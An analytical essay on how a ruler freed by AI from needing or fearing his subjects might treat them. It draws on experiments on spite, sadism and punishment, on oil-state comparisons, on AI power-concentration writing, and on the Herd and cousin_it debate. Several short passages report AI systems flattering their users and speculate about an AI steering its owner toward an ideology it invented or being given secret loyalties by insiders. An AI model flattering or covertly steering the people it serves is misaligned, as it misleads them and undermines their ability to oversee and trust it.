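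Sadism differs from spite, which Buhler, following Nicolas Macé and colleagues, describes as an intrinsic wish to frustrate what others want. Suppose a writer asks her family to burn her letters when she dies, but a rival publishes them after her death. He has frustrated her wish, but she can't suffer from it, so his act would satisfy spite but not sadism. The two often go together, because most people who thwart somebody want to see the reaction. By these definitions, the destruction of money in experiments is better evidence of spite than of sadism. Buhler also notes that spite can be useful, since someone known to be spiteful is harder to bully.

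Unlike a sadist, a spiteful ruler may not need living victims, because he can frustrate people's wish to live by killing them or, once they are dead, wreck what they cared about.

A sadistic ruler who feared nobody would probably be no less sadistic, because wanting people to suffer for its own sake doesn't depend on fearing them. He might also act on it more, since fear of revenge, prison or a bad reputation would no longer restrain him. In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, students destroyed far more of other people's money when their victims couldn't identify them. Boredom and misery seem to make people crueller, so comfort might help a little.

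### Punishment

Many people will pay to punish a stranger who has done them no harm. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) let onlookers in a dictator game spend their own money to reduce the dictator's. About 60 per cent did so when the dictator gave away less than half. In a Japanese experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, participants paid to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open when the government asked them to close during the COVID-19 pandemic. They stopped once they learned that a shop had taken safety precautions or might go bankrupt.

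Punishment usually has a practical purpose, such as deterring others or teaching the offender a lesson. A ruler who couldn't be harmed would have much less use for either. But people still have some desire to punish when it serves no practical purpose. Crockett and colleagues (2014) found that people paid to punish someone for unfair behaviour even when he would never know he had been punished and so could learn nothing from it.

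People sometimes want to punish someone who is already dead. Oliver Cromwell, who had helped bring about the execution of King Charles I, died in 1658. After the monarchy returned, Parliament had his body dug up, and in January 1661 the authorities hanged it and put the head on a pole. This may have discouraged living republicans, but it could hardly have hurt Cromwell. Execution also ends the victim's suffering, so people who think an offender deserves to suffer for a long time may object to a quick death.

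A secure ruler would face fewer new offences, since fewer people would try to overthrow him, but he would still remember old ones. He could also invent offences. If he had come to regard disrespect as a crime, he would find many guilty people among subjects who posed no danger. Still, punishing only those he considers guilty would leave most people alone, unless he thought a whole class or nation was guilty.

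### Dominance and the wish for admiration

In Turkmenistan, Niyazov put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun. He renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and made people study his book to get a driving licence. He can't have feared the pensioners whose payments he stopped, but he evidently wanted everyone to look up to him.

A ruler who wants to dominate or impress people needs them alive, which gives him a reason not to remove them, but not necessarily a reason to treat them well. If he wants to feel his power rather than just be obeyed, he may prefer subjects who bow unwillingly. People with this motive may even be drawn to attack the helpless, as Collins thought happened in the New York draft riots.

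The same motive can also lead to generosity. In the Namibian experiment, 16 per cent of the people who destroyed a partner's money had also contributed more than the median to a common fund. Jeon and Mago discuss one possible interpretation, that some people like to affect others' lives and care less about whether they help or hurt. A ruler like this might build a hospital and later destroy a town, and enjoy the attention he got for both.

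Whether security weakens the motive depends on what the ruler is insecure about. A ruler who humiliates potential rivals to keep them down could relax once he had none, but one who craves respect would still feel insecure, because force doesn't produce respect. Fast and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since the people who chose demeaning tasks already had power. A ruler who can punish any critic also has trouble believing praise, and may keep demanding more of it.

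### Fanatical ideology

The researcher David Althaus, who has written about long-term risks from harmful personalities and beliefs, uses "ideological fanaticism" for belief systems such as Nazism, Stalinism and violent religious fundamentalism. Typical signs are absolute certainty, a ban on questioning the doctrine, hatred of outsiders and dissenters, willingness to use violence, and a vision of a perfect future that seems to justify almost anything. He worries about fanatics because they may actively value suffering, which they think unbelievers deserve, and because they resist changing their minds, since they regard doubt as evil.

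Althaus cites theologians who expected the saved in heaven to take satisfaction in the torments of the damned. The example is unusually pure because the saints neither need the damned nor have reason to fear them. Thomas Aquinas thought the saints would rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, not in the pain itself. Buhler would still count wanting the damned to suffer, for the sake of the suffering itself, as sadism, even if the person who wanted it thought of it as love of justice.

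In a small pilot survey by Althaus, 22 per cent of religious participants agreed, at least tentatively, that people ought to create a hell for sinners if none existed. This is weak evidence about what anyone would do with real power, because the sample was small and agreeing with a strange hypothetical has no consequences. But it suggests that the idea isn't confined to a few eccentrics.

Whether a fanatic needs living victims depends on what he believes. The organisers of T4, the Nazi killing programme, wanted to get rid of disabled people rather than make them suffer, and had no further interest in them once they were dead. A ruler who believed in long or endless punishment would need to keep his victims alive. Other fanatics would rather convert people than kill or punish them, and could be kind to anyone who gave in.

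If a ruler thinks unbelievers deserve punishment even if they are harmless, making him safe gives him no reason to spare them. Safety may do more to weaken fanaticism that relies on fear, as many fanatical movements do. The Nazis told Germans that Jews were plotting to destroy them, and someone who felt secure might find such stories harder to believe. Survey researchers such as Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart have also argued that people who grow up in safe and prosperous societies tend to become less religious. But that happens over generations, among people who are free to compare ideas, while a ruler who seized power for a cause may surround himself with people who never question it.

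### Malevolent people in power

Sadists and fanatics may be rare in the population but more common among rulers. According to EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*, an encyclopedia-style page on a website about doing good effectively, people with malevolent traits seem more likely than average to reach powerful positions, and much more likely to do serious harm there. "Malevolence" here means what narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and similar traits have in common, since people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. The page relies on a 2020 essay by Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who cited dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

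The argument is plausible because a contest for absolute power rewards people who will betray friends and order killings, and discourages people who hate doing so. The argument should apply best to rulers who fought their way to the top, as Stalin did, and less to those who inherited a throne.

The statistical evidence is weaker. Paul Babiak and colleagues (2010) assessed 203 managers and executives and found that about 4 per cent reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with about 1 per cent or less of the general population. That was only eight people, and companies had picked all 203 for a training programme, so the sample may not have been typical. Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders. Nearly all such research is about businesses, where a ruthless manager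 can be sued or dismissed.

Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) found that experts rated autocrats as more narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic than other politicians. But the study included only 14 autocrats, and the experts already knew how they governed. Someone who sees a president jail journalists will naturally describe him as callous, so the ratings may partly reflect that knowledge.

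Even a strong selection effect could leave most rulers without these traits. If 1 per cent of people were highly malevolent and each was five times as likely as anyone else to become a ruler, about 5 per cent of rulers would be malevolent. The other 95 per cent might still neglect people they didn't need. Most malevolent traits don't include a wish for others to suffer. A psychopath who felt nothing for his subjects could let them starve, but in the noise experiment only sadism predicted who would work for the chance to hurt somebody.

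### Limits of the experiments

The stakes in all these games are tiny. According to Jeon and Mago, people destroy slightly less when the money is real than when it is hypothetical, but react in the same way to prices and inequality. Dictators also seem to give away a smaller share as the sum grows. But even a very small share of a ruler's money could help many people. A ruler who gave away 1 per cent of $1 trillion could provide $1,000 a year for ten million people.

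Ethics committees rightly forbid experiments that let people do serious harm, so nobody knows how many of the people who destroyed a stranger's 80 cents would have destroyed her house. The 11 per cent is not an estimate of how many people would torment a population, because a taste for petty nastiness may be far more common than a taste for atrocity.

Most participants were students in rich countries. They give less than other people in dictator games, which makes people in general look less generous than they are. But Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories, which suggests that laboratory experiments understate people's willingness to do harm. Rulers differ from both students and people in general. They are mostly older men who wanted power, or whose families had it, and who have spent years among people who depend on them.

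All participants also know that they are in an experiment. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues hid each dictator's choice even from the experimenter in the 1990s, giving fell by about half. Being watched has a less consistent effect on destruction. In a Namibian study with 480 participants, 15.8 per cent destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person. The rate was 29.8 per cent when they were anonymous only to the other players, but 19.4 per cent when they were anonymous to the experimenter as well. Complete secrecy therefore doesn't reliably make people nastier. However, a student who destroys money in secret still expects to return to a world where other people can judge him, unlike a ruler who no longer needs or fears anyone.

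## What a ruler freed by AI from need and fear would do

No ruler has ever been free of both need and fear, but several writers think artificial intelligence could produce one. They argue, roughly, that AI could do the work people now do, so a government could live on income from AI instead of its people's taxes. AI could also replace soldiers, police and officials, and could detect and defeat any revolt. In their view, rulers have mostly treated subjects according to how useful and how threatening they were, so a ruler who found his subjects neither would treat them according to his own preferences and the cost of what they consume.

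All this assumes that the AI does what the person controlling it intends, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A ruler whose AI had goals of its own would have reason to fear it, and his wishes might not matter for long.

### Labour and taxes

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI with oil. Like oil, AI takes a lot of capital to develop and will probably belong to a few companies and states. Steam engines needed workers to run them, whereas AI that can do a whole job replaces the worker. Drago and Laine think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. If AI brings in the money instead, a government gets no financial return on a school or a clinic.

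A government's sources of revenue roughly show how far this has gone. According to The Intelligence Curse, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would start to worry when rich countries' budgets looked more like the oil states'.

To stay solvent, governments may shift towards revenue that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a company that replaces workers with AI stops paying payroll tax on them, and that this tax mostly funds programmes such as pensions and health care. The government could tax profits instead, perhaps with a higher rate on unusually large ones. That would keep pensions funded, but the government would then lose less money when citizens fell ill, and so have less financial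 reason to keep them healthy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that a state that lives on AI profits would have less reason to develop its people's abilities.

The usual objection is that people displaced by machines have always found new work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models this. In the simulation, workers' share of national income falls while AI spreads, then recovers to between about 40 and 67 per cent, depending on how many new tasks appear for people. But the number of new tasks is assumed, and if AI could do those tasks as well, there would be no reason to expect a recovery.

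No government yet relies on AI in place of people. As of late 2026, AI does a good deal of programming and office work, but people still do most paid jobs and staff the armies, police forces and ministries. Forecasts of when this could change vary widely. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) reports that AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, while the heads of several AI companies expected something similar within a few years. The researchers answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress, and the date in the same survey was 2116 when the question was about whole occupations instead of tasks.

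### Soldiers, officials and revolt

Large undertakings have always needed large numbers of willing people. Hadshar's examples are the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million. Their leaders have to persuade staff that the work is at least acceptable. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can leak a deportation order. A ruler whose AI did these jobs would not have to worry about anyone refusing.

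He would also lose the people who make things worse. Collins thought neglect turns into cruelty partly because guards come to despise the starving people they handle. Stalin's police filled their quotas with whomever they could find. An obedient AI wouldn't come to enjoy beating prisoners, and if the ruler wanted only to ignore people, it would do no more than that. But there would also be fewer people like Hélène Sérieux, the psychiatrist whose marriage to a French minister probably helped get asylum patients their extra food.

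Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need workers and soldiers, so Hadshar expects these forms of resistance to become less effective once machines do both jobs. Drago and Laine think that a state with advanced AI would spot nearly every serious threat, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed rising. The ruler might not look like a dictator. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers them the nicest benefits, while a handful of people decide everything else.

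A ruler who had nothing to fear from crowds could still fear the few people with access to his AI. Hadshar lists several ways someone might use military AI to seize power. Developers might train it to obey one official, an insider might give it a secret loyalty, or a foreign state might hack it. Each would also threaten a ruler who had already taken power. He might therefore fear a dozen engineers but not his eight billion subjects, much as Obiang fears officers more than villagers.

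He could also be safe and not believe it. Macías and Stalin killed many people who had no means of plotting against them. Better information might help, since a ruler who knew exactly who his enemies were would have no practical reason to arrest anyone else. But he would have to trust the AI's assessment that his subjects were harmless, and a suspicious man might conclude that someone had tampered with the AI.

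Hadshar acknowledges that a ruler who did feel safe would lose his practical reasons for censoring people and torturing dissidents. She doesn't find this very reassuring, because spite or fanatical ideology could still lead him to do these things.

### Where the comparison with oil states fails

Need and fear explain a good deal of how rulers behave, but rulers' beliefs and character have always had some influence too. Drago and Laine write that powerful actors don't care about ordinary people out of the goodness of their hearts, which goes too far as a description of history. Berdymukhammedov restored Turkmenistan's pensions when the state needed pensioners no more than before, though he may have wanted popularity. Germany killed asylum patients, while France, which had less food, eventually chose to feed such patients.

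Incentives also work partly through competition between states. The Intelligence Curse gives an example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. States that ignored the change presumably lost to states that didn't. A ruler with no rivals could waste money on kindness or cruelty without the risk of being conquered for it. Drago and Laine expect several competing powers, so their argument about incentives applies much better to that world than to one with a single ruler.

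Oil rulers are an imperfect model for either world, because they still need people to run the wells, guard the palace and process visas, even if many of these workers are foreigners. They also need to sell their oil, which lets foreign buyers and their governments make demands. A ruler whose AI ran mines, farms and factories could have it make whatever he wanted without having to sell anything.

Oil also runs out, which gives its owners some reason to prepare their people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil rulers also fear coups and sometimes popular uprisings. That fear explains much of the Gulf monarchies' welfare spending and much of the torture in oil states, so both are probably higher than they would be under a ruler who was truly secure.

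Rich democracies would also start with schools and clinics already in place, whereas many of the worst-governed oil states had few before the oil arrived. One reader of Drago and Laine objected that it is easier never to build a school than to close one that people already use. Oman's welfare programmes outlasted the rebellion that prompted them, though partly because its government still feared a backlash. But Niyazov dismissed thousands of health workers with few apparent consequences for himself.

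Another reader doubted that AI would produce rents like those from oil at all. Unlike an oil field, an AI can be surpassed by a rival's better one, so its owners might have to spend everything on staying ahead. They would then be less idle than rulers who live on oil money, but hardly more generous.

### A simple account of concern and cost

Whether a secure ruler looked after people would depend on how much he cared about them and what else he could do with the resources. Suppose a ruler has ten million subjects and an AI that does all the work. One subject, Ana, lives on a small farm. The numbers here are invented to illustrate how these two factors interact.

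Let the ruler's concern for Ana be the most he would pay each year to have her live well. He values her getting by half as much, and has no preference between her being destitute and her being gone. If his concern is zero, he is indifferent to her. If it is −$4,000, he would pay up to $4,000 a year to make her suffer.

Giving Ana a good life on land he doesn't want costs him $5,000 a year. Leaving her alone costs $1,000, because he could get $900 from her fields and water and $100 from the site of her house. If he takes the fields and water but lets her stay in the house, he gives up only the $100. Expelling or killing her frees all the land but costs $300, spread over the years. Keeping her alive in a prison and hurting her costs $2,000. The table shows what each choice is worth to him in dollars a year, after costs.

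| His concern for Ana | Care | Leave alone | Abandon | Remove | Torment | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | −100 | −300 | −12,000 | Cares for her |
| $4,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −100 | −300 | −6,000 | Leaves her alone |
| $0 | −5,000 | −1,000 | −100 | −300 | −2,000 | Abandons her |
| $0, but the site of her house is worth $1,000 to him | −5,000 | −1,900 | −1,000 | −300 | −2,000 | Removes her |
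| −$4,000 | −9,000 | −3,000 | −100 | −300 | 2,000 | Torments her |

If Ana's house site is worth $100, the ruler abandons her at any level of concern between −$1,900 and $1,800. So a ruler who would pay $1,500 a year for her to live well still takes her farm, because he values the farm more. A ruler with no use for her land would have no reason to take it, even if he were completely indifferent to her. The few hundred Seminoles left in Florida's swamps in 1858 benefited from something like this lack of interest in their land.

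Greater wealth makes a ruler's feelings matter more. People who get richer usually care less about each extra dollar, so they will pay more for whatever else they want. Suppose a ruler has an income of $10 billion a year and would pay up to $100 a year to care for each of his ten million subjects. Caring for one of them, Ana, would cost $5,000 a year, so he abandons her. If AI then multiplies his income by a thousand, and the amount he would pay rises in proportion to $100,000, he will care for her. Doing the same for all his subjects would cost $50 billion a year, or half a per cent of his income.

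A ruler whose concern started at −$100 also abandons Ana while he is relatively poor, but torments her once he is rich. An indifferent ruler doesn't become kinder as he gets richer, and he may become more dangerous if his wealth gives him new uses for her land.

Rivalry has the opposite effect because it makes both kindness and cruelty more expensive. If the rich ruler has an enemy, each dollar he spends on his subjects could have bought weapons whose security is worth more than a dollar to him. With his concern at $100,000, he stops looking after Ana and leaves her alone once a dollar of weapons is worth more than $12.50 to him, and he takes her farm once it is worth more than about $56. A ruler with the opposite feelings stops tormenting her at about $53. Rivalry may also create new reasons for cruelty, because a ruler's love for his people gives his enemy a reason to threaten them.

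Most people won't kill someone just because they have little to lose by it, though the account assumes they will. Another reader of Drago and Laine pointed out that you can't generally pay a legislator $400 to kill someone who pays no taxes and doesn't vote. A second reader replied that people accept far more harm at a distance, such as when they buy cheap clothes made by children. In a milder example from American politics, Congress let an expanded tax credit for families lapse at the end of 2021, and the child poverty rate rose from 5.2 to 12.4 per cent within a year. A ruler who would never shoot Ana might tell his AI to find land for a power plant and not ask who had been living there.

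A ruler will also care about some people more than others. He might love most of his subjects and hate a few, and would then spend his fortune on both hospitals and torture chambers.

### Herd's case and cousin_it's reply

In 2026 Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated how risky it would be for powerful AI to obey one person or a few. They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month before publishing. Both would prefer that nobody built this kind of AI, or that it followed good values instead of one person's orders.

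Herd believes that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than ill. He blames competition for much of the cruelty of past rulers. A king who lost his throne might be killed and see his family tortured, and his advisers had strong reasons to lie to him. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks) and no rivals would be safer and better informed than anyone in history. He could make everybody rich by giving an order, and would give up almost nothing himself. Herd writes that "secure power probably purifies", and he expects such a ruler to become a better person over decades or centuries of safety, honest advice and criticism.

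Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent. He stresses that he is very unsure and that hardly anyone has studied the question.

In cousin_it's view, such a ruler would probably treat people badly, because subjects have usually fared worse under more powerful and less accountable rulers. Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly in the same years. An AI-assisted ruler wouldn't need labour as Leopold did, but not being needed didn't protect Native Americans in the early United States. The ruler might have enough territory to spare some for people if they were his favourite creatures, but he could also create creatures he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest.

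Even a well-meaning ruler could impose his ideology or religion on everyone. His AI wouldn't restrain him, because he would insist on one that never second-guessed him. It would flatter him until he lost touch with reality. If there were several rulers, cousin_it expects those who cared least about ordinary people to win, because helping people uses resources.

They also disagree about the alternative, giving powerful AI to many people. In cousin_it's view, spreading power has usually helped. He notes that India suffered repeated famines under British rule but none after independence, and he expects bigger powers to detect and stop most small attackers. Herd compares AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, because it can invent new weapons and build better AI. Herd argues that if many people had it, there would have to be a defence against every kind of attack, or somebody would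 have to watch everyone.

India's history is weak evidence either way about how a ruler made secure by AI would act. Indian governments after 1947 had to win elections and faced a fairly free press, so they had good reason to fear a famine. That supports cousin_it's belief in accountability. But a secure ruler would have no such reason, and Herd's hopes for him depend on his goodwill.

### Leopold, Native Americans and nearly free generosity

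A ruler with machines to tap the rubber trees would not need terror to make people harvest rubber, as Leopold's agents did, so the Congo is a poor guide to how such a ruler would behave. The difference between Leopold's treatment of Belgians and of Congolese is also hard to attribute to power alone, because he depended on Belgians for his throne but needed the Congolese only for that season's harvest.

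Native Americans are a better comparison, because settlers wanted their land more than their labour. Herd answers that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't have to mistreat people to take their resources, and asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy. His argument might hold for most land, but it wouldn't have helped the Chagos Islanders, who lived where an already rich country wanted a base.

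Herd also blames ignorance for many of the deaths under dictatorships. His example is the Ryazan affair in the Soviet Union, where a regional party chief promised to triple meat production in 1959. Officials slaughtered so many animals, including breeding stock, that output collapsed, and the party chief killed himself in 1960. An honest AI could have predicted the collapse, but rulers don't always act on bad news. When Marshal Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward in 1959, Mao purged him and continued the campaign even though a famine had begun.

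Herd's other main example is Russian serfdom. He thinks that nobles exploited their serfs mostly out of greed, and that sadism was rare. He says he learned what he knows about the period by asking AI models. Darya Saltykova, a landowner convicted in 1768 of killing 38 serfs, was notorious as an exception. But her serfs complained for years before anybody acted, so a sadistic owner could go unchecked for years even though few owners were sadists.

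In a reply to a commenter, Herd argued more simply that the ruler doesn't need to improve morally. If the ruler cares even slightly more about people's well-being than he wants them to suffer, he can tell his AI to make their lives better. In the invented example, likewise, a thousandfold increase in income turned a small concern into generous care.

Herd's argument doesn't work for a ruler who feels nothing. Herd says that people who give nothing to strangers are rare, but about a third of players in dictator games give nothing. And because Herd judges outcomes by the total approval of everyone affected, he could count a future as good even if it contained some torment. If a ruler looked after 99 per cent of his ten million subjects and hated the rest, 100,000 people would be at the mercy of someone who hated them.

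cousin_it argues that people can't be better by nature than their present behaviour shows. If they were as kind as Herd thinks, there wouldn't be so much easily preventable homelessness. This is a fair challenge, though generosity is still far from free. Hadshar notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the world's three richest men are worth over $1 trillion. Giving each of those people another dollar a day would cost $292 billion a year and exhaust the three fortunes in about three and a half years. A ruler a thousand times richer would face a much easier choice. Still, the three men could help millions of people without noticing the expense, and most rich people give away far less than they could.

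### Whether secure power improves people

No experiment has tested Herd's claim that safety makes powerful people better. He relies on the general idea that people behave better when they aren't threatened and change more over a lifetime than we tend to assume.

One commenter objected that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might want to control culture to stay admired. Herd agreed this was a concern but thought the easiest way to be liked would be to give people what they wanted. He added that the ruler could also have his AI make everyone admire him, and that this need not hurt them much. However, Fast and colleagues' experiment suggests that people with power but no respect may choose to humiliate others.

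Comfort may make a ruler complacent. A thought experiment from the same debate involves a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no difficulty he hasn't requested. He probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself, and an adult might not do much better.

Herd thinks time favours humanity, because the ruler would have centuries to ask his AI how to do better. But he could also make a request that ended his reflection, such as asking the AI to remove his doubts. Suppose he has a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently choosing a good future and a 3 per cent chance of permanently choosing a different one. However long he lives, his chance of choosing the good future first never rises above one in four. Centuries of reflection help only if good decisions are more likely to become permanent than bad ones.

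Herd says he uses "purify" to mean making the ruler's values more coherent. That is good if the ruler mostly wishes people well and very bad if he doesn't, and Herd accepts that someone could reflect carefully and still want others to suffer. Coherence could also make a ruler with mixed feelings worse. A man who hates heretics but can't bear to see them cry might give up either the hatred or the pity after long reflection.

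Good intentions don't rule out cruelty either. One commenter joked that a world run by good people would have no torture, only "incentives", and that if these made bad people's lives hell, the bad people would have chosen it. Herd replied that the incentives could be extra enjoyment for behaving well. The commenter answered that this was the same kind of rationalisation, made easier to accept.

Herd gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a horrible one, which leaves almost no chance of a ruler who simply neglects people, whether by forgetting about them or by letting them die. Yet rulers such as Obiang have mostly neglected the people they neither needed nor feared. Herd expects such neglect to pass because he doubts that anyone would stay so unimaginative for ever. He may be right over a thousand years, but neglected people who lose their food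 supply die within months.

His figure for horrible outcomes is plausible, but little evidence supports it. He guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic toward most others, and accepts that such people are more common among the powerful. Nobody has measured well how common they are in either group.

### Flattery and an AI that tells the truth

Herd admits that current AI systems flatter their users and that training tends to make them do so. He expects the flattery to fade as systems become more capable, since an AI that can't tell truth from wishful thinking would be bad at strategy and invention. A ruler who wanted flattery from a superintelligence would then have to ask for it and would remember having done so.

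An AI can know the truth without volunteering it. It could give a ruler an accurate count of enemy missiles and also tell him, falsely, that his people adore him. He needs only the truth about threats to keep his power. cousin_it thinks the American government's demand that models from the AI company Anthropic not restrict it shows what rulers will want. Demanding that AI follow orders isn't quite the same as demanding flattery, but a ruler who can insist on obedience can also insist on being flattered.

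Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and he thinks this could also lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic. An honest AI would remove ignorance as an excuse, but it would help Ana only if the ruler asked about her and cared about the answer.

The AI could also influence the ruler. One commenter noted that an AI might nudge its owner toward helping everyone, but could just as easily interest him in Confucianism, Scientology or a new ideology it invented. In that case, the people who trained the AI might matter as much as the ruler.

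### Preferred creatures and rival rulers

Whether a ruler would replace people with creatures he preferred depends on what he values. If he wants company or applause, AI could probably make something more charming and grateful than most of his subjects. But if he cares about particular people, he probably won't want substitutes, just as people who love a bad-tempered old dog don't usually swap it for a better one. Rulers care about some people in this way, but seldom about millions of strangers.

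He could also keep both, since making new favourites doesn't require getting rid of anyone. Replacing people would mean removing them if they competed with the new favourites for something scarce, or if he wanted as much happiness as possible from the available land and energy. The second motive is awkward for Herd, who expects most people's reflection to lead to roughly libertarian utilitarianism, which would promote everyone's well-being while respecting their freedom. A strict utilitarian might replace human beings with minds that were happier and needed fewer resources. Whether the ruler did so would depend on how strongly he held the libertarian part.

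The two writers disagree most about competition. In the comments, cousin_it argued that competition can use up any amount of wealth, so there will never be enough to make generosity free. Herd thinks a period of intense rivalry would be short, and that even 1 per cent of a fast-growing economy would make everyone better off than ever before. Another reader suggested testing the disagreement by asking whether each writer supported a wealth tax. Herd said he did, at least during the transition, but that he was mainly concerned with what came afterwards.

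A ruler who gives away a little each year may fall behind a rival only slowly. Suppose two rivals start equal, and each would grow by 30 per cent a year if he reinvested everything. If one gives away 1 per cent of his output each year and so grows by 29.7 per cent, he is about 2 per cent behind after ten years and 11 per cent behind after fifty. That gap might not matter if each can deter the other, but it might matter a great deal if the slightly stronger side can wipe out the weaker one. In that case, even a kind ruler would be tempted to postpone his generosity until after he had won.

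### Whether people left alone could support themselves

The Intelligence Curse predicts that ordinary people will be unable to support themselves once nobody wants their labour. This doesn't follow if they keep their land and their freedom to trade. A thousand villagers who feed, clothe and teach one another can keep doing so even if machines elsewhere do everything better. They can't sell much to the ruler's economy, but they can still sell to each other. Drago and Laine argue that parents may want human teachers but nobody will have a reason to fund the schools. Parents in a village with its own farms could fund a school themselves.

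North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal is a small example of a state leaving alone people it neither needs nor fears. Perhaps a hundred people live there by hunting, fishing and gathering, and India has largely left them alone. But they never depended on the outside world, and India forbids anyone else to approach.

Most people couldn't live like this. More than half the world's people live in towns and cities, and most of them own no farmland. Even farmers depend on fertiliser, fuel and spare parts from elsewhere. By common estimates, synthetic nitrogen fertiliser feeds about half of the world's population. Many people with diabetes need factory-made insulin. Leaving eight billion people alone would therefore mean leaving them a working industrial economy, including its gas fields and ports.

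They could also lose their land through ordinary market forces. Suppose a tenant pays $200 a year for a hectare that earns her $500, and an AI company offers the owner $5,000 to cover it with solar panels. If the owner accepts, the tenant loses her living. Commenters on AI often mention the English enclosures, in which landowners fenced off land that villagers had used in common. They disagree about whether the harm to the villagers outweighed the later gains in farming and industry. But many of the dispossessed could at least work for wages on farms and in factories, because employers needed them.

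A secure ruler would also want to stay secure. Herd thinks preventing anyone from developing new weapons or a rival superintelligence would take close monitoring of computing and manufacturing. A ruler who took that advice might let people farm but forbid them advanced computers and laboratories, including some they needed to make medicines. Even if he wished them no harm and had no interest in their land, he would be abandoning them unless he supplied the medicines they could no longer make.

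## Which of these outcomes would be worse than extinction

People who lost factory-made medicines because of a secure ruler's precautions would die younger, some of them painfully, but most would probably still be glad to be alive. A prisoner whom the ruler kept alive in order to hurt her might not be. Her future could plausibly be worse than human extinction, while the future of those without medicines probably wouldn't be, though this depends on what "worse than extinction" means.

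### Two meanings of "worse than extinction"

A future can be worse than extinction for the people who live in it, if dying early or never existing would have been better for them. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, compares a fatal car crash to lifelong torture with no hope of escape, and thinks the torture is arguably worse. A future can also be worse than extinction overall, if its suffering outweighs everything good in it, since an empty world contains neither and counts as zero.

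These two tests can give opposite answers. If a ruler looks after 99 per cent of his ten million subjects and torments the other 100,000, the outcome is worse than extinction for those 100,000. But there are 99 well-treated people for every victim, so the future as a whole is still better than extinction if a year of torment is less than 99 times as bad as a good year is good. Nobody knows how to measure that ratio, and some people think no number of good years could make up for the torment.

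"Extinction" is ambiguous too. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, separates the process of dying out from the condition of being extinct. The process may involve billions of violent deaths, or none if people stop having children. He thinks the condition isn't bad at all, just as a planet that never had life isn't a disaster. People who think extinction is terrible often care most about the happy generations who would never exist.

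The usual term for the worst futures is "s-risk", short for suffering risk. Daniel compares s-risks with extinction by how many individuals each outcome affects and how bad it is for each of them. Extinction affects every future generation and removes everything valuable. An s-risk would also remove what is good, but it would add severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far.

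Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, counts an outcome as an s-risk only if it involves several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, which excludes even factory farming. The torment of 100,000 people would fall far short of that threshold, although it would be worse than extinction for each of them. Daniel imagines a universe that is a quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, which would count as an s-risk even though some people would prefer it to an empty universe.

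### How the answer depends on the moral view

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several moral views that would judge the ruler with 100,000 victims differently. Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, so they would prefer his world to extinction if a year of torment were, say, only ten times as bad as a good year is good. People with suffering-focused views give suffering extra weight. The strictest believe that no amount of happiness can justify adding certain kinds of suffering, so for them even one victim of torment would make the future worse than a painless extinction.

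Others accept what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone whose life is good. They would count the happiness of the 9.9 million people already alive. But if the ruler's system lasted for centuries, the happiness of the 99 per cent's descendants would not offset the suffering of victims born later.

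All these views have consequences that many people reject. The strictest suffering-focused view implies that it would be better for everyone to die painlessly than for billions to live well while one person was tormented. Classical utilitarianism implies that the torment of 100,000 people can be justified by other people's comfort.

Knutsson tries to avoid adding up totals and asks who bears a risk and who gains from it. It may be justified to endanger pedestrians by driving a little too fast to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not to give a passenger more pleasure. He thinks it is especially wrong to expose people to extreme suffering without their consent when the benefit goes to someone else and doesn't relieve anything bad.

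By this standard, the comfort of the 99 per cent doesn't excuse the treatment of the rest. Knutsson applies similar reasoning to keeping humanity going for the sake of a wonderful future. If things went wrong, the victims would not be the people who would have enjoyed that future, so they would never have had a chance of the benefit. But every child faces some risk of extreme suffering and can't consent to it, so the argument also seems to count against having children. Knutsson partly accepts this, remarking that not creating people is an exceptionally effective way to spare them disasters.

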